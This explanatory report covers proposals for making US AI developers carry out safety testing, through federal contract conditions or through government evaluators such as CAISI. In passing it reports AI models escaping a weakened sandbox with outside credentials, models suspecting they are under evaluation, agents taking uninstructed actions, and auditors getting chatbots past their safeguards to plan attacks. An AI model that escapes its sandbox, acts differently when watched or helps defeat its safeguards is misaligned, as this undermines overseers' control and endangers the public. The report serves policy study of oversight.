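# Government contracts and direct government oversight as ways to make AI companies carry out safety testing

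## What safety testing is, and how a government can require it

Safety testing of artificial intelligence (AI) checks whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves in unintended ways, or has safeguards that a user can defeat. The term applies mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. A few companies build them, and in the United States those companies largely decide for themselves which tests to run and what to do about the results. One proposal would change this by requiring companies that want to sell AI to federal agencies to accept testing duties in their contracts. Government staff would take part in the tests.

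The Associated Press (2026) explained in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* that a federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. No federal body does all three for AI models.

### What evaluators look for

Much safety testing examines whether a model could help with serious crimes, by breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological or chemical weapon. The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can score. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released a benchmark for chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with the US government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A high score doesn't show whether a real person would get further with the model than without it. Researchers test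 this with uplift studies, which typically give one group access to AI, withhold it from another and compare how well each performs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) noted that such studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment.

Developers then use the results to assign the model a level of concern. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level the company calls CB-1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

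Evaluators also test for actions that nobody requested. This concern has grown with agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency introduced the term "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies do not treat an action as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it.

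To measure this tendency, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

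Safeguards are the filters and trained refusals meant to stop users with bad intentions from misusing a capable model. Testers try to get past them, often by posing as such a user. Cybernews reported in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that auditors from the US Government Accountability Office tried this on four public chatbots in spring 2026 and got past the safeguards of all four.

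### When testing happens, and who does it

Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model reaches customers or the public, gets most of the attention. An agent can also do damage earlier, during training, during a test, or while the developer's own staff are using it. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the October practices therefore include a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use. Testing can also continue after release.

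The developer normally does most of this work, but it may also bring in outside evaluators and give a government body access. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, two private evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the underlying model. Private evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation. The Associated Press noted that the big AI companies can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

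The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which Axios traced to a 2023 executive order (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). It became CAISI in 2025 and since autumn 2026 has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST says the center's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's description mentions no power to demand a model or delay a release.

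OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with the centre in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

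CAISI is small for a job of this size. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director, the Associated Press reported.

### One model, from the question to the release decision

A hypothetical developer has just trained a new model, Model M, and hopes to release it within weeks. The rest of this example follows a real test of OpenAI models, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026.

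The developer needs a question narrow enough to answer, so it asks whether Model M, working alone, could take control of a well-defended company network. Before anyone sees a result, it also writes down that if M succeeds in more than one run in ten, the public will get only a version that refuses hacking work.

The evaluators then simulate a company network for Model M to attack. They secure it as a competent firm would, leave no deliberate way in, and choose a goal that they can observe, such as obtaining an administrator's password data. AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, followed this plan. A security company helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The developer hands over the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, as they were in AISI's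 test, because a refusal could hide the ability that the evaluators want to measure.

Model M attempts the task a dozen times, because the same model can take a different path each time. An older model attempts it under the same conditions for comparison. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

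If M gets in nine times out of twelve, the evaluators still have to find out how. When AISI examined its own test, it found that a wrongly configured router had let the models reach internal services from the start, which the designers had not intended. The network also had no security team to respond to an intrusion. Both facts are reasons to expect less success against a real, well-staffed organisation. But AISI also pointed out that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. A poor score therefore shows only that a model failed under one set of conditions, and somebody with more money or patience may get further with the same model.

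In M's case, the evaluators repair a similar fault, repeat the runs and get seven successes out of twelve, well above the developer's threshold. A separate team then attacks the safeguards on the version that customers would receive. It finds two ways around them, and the developer blocks both.

The results go to the executives who decide on release. They can delay M, release it with strong safeguards, restrict it to vetted customers, or disregard the line and release it anyway. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic combined safeguards with restricted access. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for direct access to Mythos. So far in this example, nothing requires M's developer to be as careful.

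### Four duties that "testing" can mean

A law, contract or promise that mentions testing may require a company to run a test, run it well, report the result, or act on the result. A company can do one of these things and neglect the others.

A duty to run a test is the easiest kind to write down and check, since records will usually show whether a test took place before release. But it achieves little by itself, because a weak test would satisfy it. The developer of Model M could have asked the model forty multiple-choice questions and truthfully said it had tested for cyber risk.

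To test a model well, evaluators need the right version of it, enough attempts, a sound setup, and a serious effort to draw out everything it can do. They also need to check how the model reached its answer. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that evaluators who check only whether an agent booked the correct flight could miss a huge mistake along the way.

A contract can require good testing only if the parties have some standard for what good testing is, and those standards are new. CAISI published draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft on uplift studies followed in November, with comments open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

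Even careful evaluators face problems that following a checklist can't solve. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reported. Results also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study and found that the AI models had often given the novices wrong advice. Such advice had become more accurate by 2026, so a reassuring result from 2025 is weak evidence about a current model, and a testing requirement has to include retesting.

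A developer might report on its testing to the public, a customer, a government agency or nobody, and might disclose its full method or only a single sentence. The findings may stay private even when the government is involved. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, although its staff kept evaluating models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

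The duty to act on the result gives the other three duties their practical value. It requires a threshold, a consequence for crossing it, and a person with the authority to decide that a model has crossed it. At the developer of Model M, that person works for a company that loses sales if the release is delayed. A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel weapons. There can be good reasons for such a change, but under a purely voluntary policy no outsider has to approve it.

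### The routes open to a government

The weakest option is a voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company that no law or contract enforces. A testing agreement goes somewhat further by giving a government body, such as CAISI, access to a model for evaluation without a purchase. The government can also use procurement, the process and rules by which it buys goods and services, to make testing a term of the purchase contract. It can require a licence for an activity and grant licences only to firms whose products have passed tests, much as regulators do with new medicines. Or it can pass a statute that requires testing directly.

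| Route | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The company that made it, morally but not legally | The company, auditors it hires, the press | Damage to reputation |
| Testing agreement | The developer that signs, on the terms it accepted | Government evaluators, using the access the developer gives | Usually the end of the arrangement |
| Purchase contract | The supplier, and its subcontractors if the contract extends the term to them | The buying agency, which may rely on the supplier's own statement | Withheld payment, termination or damages; possible liability for false claims |
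| Condition of a licence | Every firm that wants to carry on the licensed activity | The licensing authority, normally in advance | Refusal, suspension or loss of the licence |
| Statute | Every developer that meets the law's definition | A regulator, a court, or auditors whom the law requires | Fines, court orders, in some cases prosecution |

These are typical forms, and a particular contract or law may differ from them. A licensing scheme normally needs a statute too, but the authority checks before the activity begins, whereas an ordinary statute may let a company go ahead and penalise it later.

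A route that binds a company more firmly does not necessarily require more of it. A statute can require only a published report, while a promise can include all four duties, including the threshold and the consequence. The routes can also work together. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the US government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement.

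### What binds developers in December 2026, and what people want instead

No general federal statute requires developers to test frontier models before release. Federal safety standards and compulsory independent evaluation were still proposals on 4 December 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House accord, under which six technology companies agreed in September to internal controls and outside audits, is voluntary, as are CAISI's testing agreements and the October practices on incidents. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, set up a government review of certain frontier models that is voluntary in name. The binding rules that apply beyond individual contracts come from the states, several of which have passed AI laws. A company that sells to the government must also carry out any testing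 its contract requires.

There are five positions on what should change. Supporters of contract conditions want federal agencies to buy only from companies that accept testing requirements. Supporters of direct oversight want government evaluators to take part in the tests, so that officials don't have to rely on a company's account of them. Defenders of company-led testing would leave it to developers, who know their models best, and to auditors the developers hire. Critics of the government's double role fear that an administration that both buys and oversees AI could use one power to abuse the other. Advocates of general legislation want a law that requires testing by every developer, including those that never sell to the government.

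## The case for making testing a condition of government contracts

Model M's developer set a threshold, tested its model carefully and repaired the safeguards, but no law required it to do any of this. A government contract could require each step. It would name the company responsible for the test and give the buying agency the right to inspect the work, and the company would lose money if it broke the terms. Agencies can already set conditions on what they buy, so they would not have to wait for Congress to pass a new law.

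Schoemaker (2024) made an early version of this case in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. He pointed out that the Biden administration had no means of enforcing the voluntary commitments it had obtained from leading AI companies. Purchasing rules could provide a means, because federal agencies award more than $760 billion in contracts each year. Only $3.3 billion of that, less than half of one per cent, went to AI in 2022, so the pressure on developers comes more from the sales they hope to make than from current ones. Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, observed in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the major frontier developers already supply the government and all want more of its business.

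Supporters also expect testing requirements in government contracts to influence how companies treat their commercial customers. Schoemaker noted that companies which build a process to satisfy a federal requirement often use it for commercial customers too. Axios' *AI+ Government* made the same point about the Defense Department, the government's largest buyer of technology. The effect could be especially strong for frontier models, since the same underlying model often serves both federal and commercial customers. A test that reveals a dangerous ability in the federal version is therefore also informative about the commercial one.

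Part of the case is that any careful customer wants to know whether a product works and is secure. In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the White House budget office to keep and improve testing requirements in federal purchasing. Its *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025) lists five risks to test for: false answers, failure to follow human commands, weak security, leaks of protected data, and the capacity for destructive action. The first four threaten the agency that buys the model, but the fifth may mainly threaten other people. A model that drafts letters for a federal office may never harm that office, even if it could help a stranger make a weapon. If the government requires a test for destructive capacity, it is using its purchasing power to protect the public as well as itself.

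### The proposal of May 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another advocacy group, proposed this most directly in a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had recently raised fears of AI-assisted hacking, and the White House reportedly intended to screen frontier models before release. The group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the plan and argued that frontier models had become too important to national security to leave to developers' discretion. Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, reported for Reuters that the group wanted the government to withhold contracts from companies that failed the review.

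The rules would apply to a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. The government would count affiliated companies together, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting itself up. Carson preferred thresholds for developers because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the computing power it uses. A threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date. Spending and revenue thresholds would also spare small firms.

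The review would cover cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson suggested it could also cover other areas, including self-replication, deception of human overseers and the automation of AI research. NIST and CAISI would develop the test methods. A developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release" to be eligible for federal contracts. The group also wanted developers to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Together these measures cover all four testing duties, from running a test to acting on the result.

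An ordinary contract term governs the goods the government buys. Requiring a green light for release would go further, because a developer that wanted federal business would need official approval before offering its model to anyone. The condition would work much like a licence for that developer, though a company willing to give up federal sales could ignore it. The letter does not specify who would give the green light or what test result a model would need to get it.

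Carson treated the contract condition as a first step. He warned that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order. He urged Trump to work with Congress to put the system into law and to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties. He also proposed protections against political misuse, including a public catalogue of methods and findings. Government reviewers would have to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. In August the group published a broader plan. Rocco summarised it in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* as minimum federal standards for every covered developer's safety framework, with independent checks on compliance.

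### From solicitation to penalty

A federal purchase usually begins with a solicitation, a document in which the agency describes what it wants, its terms and how it will choose between offers. The agency can make testing a pass/fail condition and reject any bidder that has not completed the test, or it can give tested products a scoring advantage, so that an untested product can still win but has to be cheaper or better in other respects. Tillipman argues that the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because it changes what companies do before anyone has announced a mandate. An agency can later turn the advantage into a pass/fail condition.

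Before awarding the contract, the contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, decides whether the bidder is "responsible", meaning able and fit to perform the work. Tillipman notes that the officer may consider a company's participation in frontier-model testing at this stage too, where it is relevant to security or performance.

After the award, the testing duty becomes a clause in the contract. Most clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases, which the Trump administration is rewriting. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* explains that almost all agencies have already adopted interim versions, and that officials plan 12 proposed rules to revise the whole text. The plan includes moving requirements not set by statute out of the rulebook and into guidance. A new testing clause without a statute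 behind it would go against that trend, although the same administration has added AI clauses of its own. Some defence agreements fall outside the FAR, so the parties must negotiate any inspection rights and remedies themselves.

When the contractor delivers, the agency inspects the product and decides whether to accept it. The standard clause for commercial products, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items* (2014), allows the government to inspect or test anything the contractor offers for acceptance. If the product falls short, the agency can demand a repair, a replacement or repeated work at no extra cost, or seek a lower price. These rights are weaker for AI testing than they look. SamSearch's *FAR 12.402—Acceptance* explains that the government's standard approach to commercial products relies on the contractor's own assurances. The standard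 right also covers only the delivered product, so an agency that wants to see a developer's test logs or unreleased models has to negotiate a separate right. Tillipman (2026) concluded in a working paper that the government's failure to secure enough audit rights and transparency when it buys AI commercially matters more than the public argument about how it may use the models.

The agency may also ask the contractor to certify that it has met the testing terms. If nobody checks the certification, the agency is relying on self-attestation, which proved unreliable when the Pentagon used it for contractors' cybersecurity.

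Many federal contractors build their services on another company's model, so the company that signs the contract may be unable to run the safety test itself. A flow-down term addresses this by requiring the main contractor to include the same obligation in its agreements with suppliers. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" applies to subcontractors at every level, according to Tillipman. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the General Services Administration's new AI clause covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Even without a flow-down term, a contractor that is responsible for its supplier's model has good reason to demand the same commitments from that supplier.

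If the contractor breaks the testing terms, the agency can refuse the product, withhold payment or end the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government can terminate a contract for cause when the contractor fails to meet its terms, or for convenience when the government has its own reasons to end it. A poor record can count against the company when it next bids, and in serious cases the government can temporarily exclude it from new contracts. Tillipman described a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

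The heaviest penalty comes from the False Claims Act, which makes a contractor liable for knowingly false claims for government money. Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking whether the test took place. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could affect the government's decision to pay. The Department of Energy's instructions for its "unbiased AI" clause therefore describe compliance as material to both the contract award and payment.

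### An invented clause, from drafting to breach

Suppose a federal agency wants an AI assistant to search and summarise its case files. The assistant will work inside the agency's network, so officials want to know what it could do there if it misbehaved or if someone misused it. The contract will probably go to an integrator (a company that builds services from other companies' models) that plans to use Model M.

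The agency's first draft has one sentence: "The contractor shall test the model for cyber risk before delivery." A technical adviser objects that forty multiple-choice questions would satisfy it. The agency asks CAISI for help and writes a second draft, which relies on a published test and a list of approved assessors, both imaginary.

> (a) Before delivering the model or any update to it, the contractor shall have the model attempt CAISI's published network attack test at least twelve times, with its cyber safeguards switched off.
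>
> (b) An assessor from the government's approved list shall observe the attempts and examine how the model reached each result.
>
> (c) The contractor shall send the agency the results and full logs within ten days.
>
> (d) If the model succeeds in more than one in ten attempts, the contractor shall deliver only a version that refuses hacking work, and only after the assessor has tried to defeat its safeguards.
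>
> (e) The contractor shall certify compliance with these terms each time it submits an invoice, and shall include them in its agreement with the model's developer.

The agency rejects any bidder that does not accept the clause. One bidder drops out because its model supplier will not switch off the safeguards for an outside test. Model M's developer agrees because it wants the federal business, and the integrator wins the contract.

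At first the clause works as the agency intended. Model M again succeeds too often, so paragraph (d) applies, and the agency accepts the restricted version once the developer has repaired its safeguards. The developer does the same work it did voluntarily, but it can no longer ignore its threshold.

Eight months later the developer finishes an update behind schedule, so it makes three attempts and does not call the assessor. The integrator installs the update without asking about the test and certifies compliance on its next invoice. The agency notices that no logs have arrived and requests them.

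The agency can now refuse the update, insist on all twelve attempts at no extra cost and withhold payment. If the integrator cannot fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for cause and record the failure for other agencies to see. The integrator may claim its losses from the developer under their contract. Government lawyers will ask whether the integrator signed the certification with reckless disregard for its truth. They may also look at the developer, because the False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim.

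Meanwhile the developer has released the updated Model M to the public. The clause does not prevent this because it covers only the model that the agency receives, whereas the eligibility condition in Carson's letter would cover the public release. Enforcement also depends on the agency's willingness to act. If its staff have come to rely on the assistant, ending the contract will hurt them too, and officials may settle for a late test and a warning.

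### How a voluntary review could become a market requirement

One agency's clause affects only one purchase, but Tillipman's article explains how a testing requirement could spread through the whole federal market without a law that licenses AI models. She wrote it three weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Tillipman accepts that this disclaimer may be sincere but argues that government purchasing can make participation compulsory anyway. She identifies three pathways, from the most formal and visible to the least.

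Congress could write the requirement into purchasing law. Tillipman cites as a precedent Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies that wanted federal sales had to document that their products met the standard. Other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, even though the law never regulated the commercial market. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

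The president could also act without Congress, by issuing an order that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and individual agencies then turn into purchasing rules. The "unbiased AI" clause came about this way. Tillipman gives a longer-running example, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. It began as OMB guidance and soon became, in practice, a requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress later wrote it into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act.

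The least formal pathway needs no government-wide rule. One agency might award points for participation in the review, another might mention it when judging a bidder's responsibility, and a large contractor might require it of suppliers. Most agencies cannot assess a frontier model's cyber abilities themselves, and none wants to have chosen a model that later causes a serious incident. Officials therefore have a strong reason to favour a developer that has completed a government evaluation, even when the solicitation does not require one.

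Section 508 and FedRAMP are good evidence that purchasing rules can change what companies build, but weaker evidence that such rules would work for safety testing. A vendor can document that a screen reader works with its software, and an assessor can check a cloud service against a list of security controls. Testing for dangerous abilities is different because it depends on the company searching hard for unwelcome facts about its own product.

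Tillipman describes this route but also criticizes it. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered frontier models, using a classified threshold. The order gives developers no right to receive the assessment and no way to contest it in court. A company could therefore lose sales because of a standard it has never seen. Tillipman accepts that officials must keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them, but she does not accept that the standard itself should be secret.

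*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) made the same distinction, pointing out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which wanted to tie contracts to testing, joined other groups in calling for the White House to publish its review framework, warning of a loss of public trust.

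Tillipman would have CAISI publish the standards, accredited outside assessors run much of the testing, and the National Security Agency contribute classified information about threats. Her earlier paper, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026), called regulation by contract inadequate because it binds only the parties that sign and because disputes often end months or years after the damage. That paper was about how companies might limit the military's use of AI. Delay is less of a problem when the government is enforcing a testing duty, because an agency can refuse a product or withhold payment at once. But contract conditions still don't apply to a developer that never sells to the government, directly or through another company.

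### What a contract cannot describe

The hypothetical clause specifies twelve attempts because an inspector can count them, but it cannot specify how hard the evaluators should try. A skilled team might spend weeks improving the model's supporting software or studying failed attempts for signs that the model nearly succeeded. A less motivated team could follow every instruction and learn much less.

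Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a model of what happens when a government hires a private company under one. The company can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but reduces the quality of the service by an amount worth *b(e)*. Improving quality creates a benefit worth *β(i)*, after the extra expense. The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts or to require the improvements. The net gain to society is

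*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*

The contractor, however, chooses its effort to maximise

*c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*

The contractor ignores the loss of quality, *b(e)*, because the government bears it. The contractor also counts only half of the benefit from improvement, because it must negotiate with the government to be paid extra for better work, and under the model's assumptions the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

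Some invented figures show the effect on testing. Suppose the developer of Model M could save $300,000 by replacing its expert evaluators with junior staff who follow written instructions. Reorganising the work would cost $100,000, and the agency would lose information worth $250,000. The developer makes the change because it gains $200,000, even though society as a whole loses $50,000. Now suppose the developer could spend $100,000 on a better test that would be worth $150,000 to the agency. It expects to receive only half of that benefit, $75,000, so it doesn't spend the money.

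In practice, the problem could be worse. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the money it saves, though they acknowledge that this may not always be true. If cutting an evaluator's job means that a company misses its model's ability to attack hospitals or power stations, the losses could far exceed the salary saved. Hart and colleagues also assume that the government can see the drop in quality but cannot prove it to a court. An agency with no AI specialists may not see it at all. *Governance as a “Blocker”* describes a federal purchasing workforce already shrinking through retirements, buyouts and job cuts.

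Hart and colleagues applied their model to private prisons and found the same weakness in their contracts. Many of the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons concerned procedures. The standards typically required a prison to have a written policy on a subject but usually didn't specify what the policy should say. A testing clause that requires only a published safety framework would have the same weakness.

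The company ESMOR won a federal contract for a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, with a very low bid. The contract specified what kinds of guards to hire, but ESMOR stayed within its terms while hiring people who had guarded goods in warehouses. It also broke the training requirements, and the immigration service failed to use the powers it had. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards fled and called the police from a pay phone. Better wording might have stopped the company from hiring warehouse guards, but it would not have made the immigration service enforce the training rules. One case cannot show how often this happens, and Hart and colleagues found no systematic evidence on quality in private prisons.

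They were much more optimistic about weapons. A government can require a missile to hit a target at a given range and then test whether it does, so the contract can describe most of the quality that matters. Some AI requirements are similar. For example, an agency can require a model's safeguards to resist a fixed set of attacks, and then run those attacks. A search for unknown dangers is closer to the prison case, because nobody can list in advance everything a good evaluator should try.

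Their model doesn't automatically favour testing by civil servants either. A government employee cannot cut quality without official approval but also gains less from inventing something better. Private provision therefore looks stronger where innovation matters most, and AI testing methods are still new.

### Published methods, outside assessors and supervisors on site

Supporters of contract conditions can reply that the gap can narrow. Each time CAISI publishes a method, agencies can put more of what makes a good test into their contracts. A clause could specify the spending limit for each attempt, the supporting software, and a review of the transcripts. A developer would then have fewer ways to save money without breaking the terms. The methods would need regular revision as models improved, and a contract that referred only to the version in force at signing would soon be out of date.

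Outside assessors can deal with some of the remaining problems. Under FedRAMP, an outside auditor examines a cloud service and reports to both the company and the government, but the government decides whether to authorise the service. Schoemaker recommended a similar arrangement for AI. He thought it practical because the auditor would examine a single product and not a company's entire operations. Since audits are expensive, he would reserve them for higher-risk systems. An experienced assessor can recognise a half-hearted attempt that satisfies the written rules. But assessors also work under contract, and those that depend on developers for future business have an incentive to be less thorough. Accrediting assessors helps only if the government is willing to remove those that do poor work.

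A government can also appoint its own official to supervise a contractor on site. Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, in *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, studied 13 prisons in the Brazilian state of Paraná between 2001 and 2006. Private companies operated six of them under government-appointed wardens, and the state ran the other seven. The contracts contained no quality standards, so the theory predicted that the private companies would save money in ways that harmed prisoners. In 2004, the estimated cost per prisoner was about 10% higher in the state-run prisons. Yet after adjusting for differences between the prisons and their inmates, the researchers found fewer deaths and escapes in the privately operated ones, and no significant difference in legal help.

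This is encouraging for anyone who wants officials to supervise AI testing, but the sample was small and the privately operated prisons were newer. Every private prison in the sample also had a government warden, so the comparison cannot show how much of the result was due to the warden.

A supervisor can fail as well. Cabral and colleagues considered a warden who could take a bribe to overlook poor service, and worked out how much the job must be worth to keep the warden honest. Their condition is

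*w ≥ αC(1 − δ) / (δμ)*

Here *w* is the monthly value of the job to the warden, *C* is what the company saves by neglecting quality, and *α* is the share of the saving it would pay as a bribe. The chance that the warden's job continues each month is *δ*, and *μ* is the chance that a warden who accepts the bribe loses the job as a result. Suppose the company saves $1,000 a month and offers half of it, and *δ* is 0.9. If the chance of dismissal is 50%, the job must be worth at least $111 a month to the warden. If the chance is 10%, it must be worth at least $556.

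Cabral and colleagues argue that journalists, prosecutors and human rights groups raise the chance of dismissal by publicizing poor service. A government supervisor whose findings on an AI model stay secret would face much less of that pressure.

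## The case for government evaluators taking part in the tests

The agency in the hypothetical contract discovered the skipped test only because no logs arrived. If the developer had sent tidy logs from a weak test, the agency's staff might well have accepted them. Supporters of direct oversight argue that a duty to test is worth little when only the tested company sees how the test went, so they want government evaluators to examine the model themselves.

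Some of the case for government evaluators would justify bringing in any competent outsider, whether or not they work for the government. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that the companies racing to release AI products also decide whether those products are safe, whereas drug companies must run clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. Making AI companies publish more would only partly solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers have good reasons to keep many safety and security details confidential, and that it takes an expert to interpret them. It therefore proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to a developer's systems.

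One argument for using government staff in particular is that they can have access to classified information. An evaluator judging whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous has to know which facts matter, and governments classify many of those facts. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier (a program that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones). *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reported that Anthropic was already using the classifier on real conversations with Claude, and that early data suggested it worked well.

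Government evaluators have no sales at stake and, unlike private assessors, no future business with developers to protect. But officials face political pressure, and an agency waiting to use the model may be as impatient as the developer.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat whose bill would make government review compulsory, argued in November 2026 that outside evaluators are useful to developers but can't take the government's place, because they have too little capacity and no security clearances, according to MeriTalk. His point about clearances is good, since a private evaluator cannot test for a threat that the government will not describe to it. His point about capacity is weaker because CAISI has little capacity itself. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, according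 to its *GPT-5.6* system card. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that search would cost 7% of CAISI's annual budget.

### How CAISI's testing works

CAISI's first two voluntary agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, were memorandums of understanding. They provided for the centre to receive major new models before and after public release, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The centre and each company would also do joint research on how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums are not legally binding.

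When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated the two older ones. The new terms reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 policy programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major US frontier developer was now taking part.

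CAISI often receives versions of models with weakened safeguards, which lets evaluators see what a model can do. They can then test the version for customers to see how hard a user would have to work to reach the same abilities. Classified settings matter when a test draws on secret information about weapons or hostile states. Experts from other agencies also comment on the work through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to study AI and national security.

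CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides what to change. NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements". NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations, so the arrangement is in regular use, but the count doesn't show how thorough the tests were, because an afternoon of benchmark testing and a month of expert attacks could each count as one evaluation.

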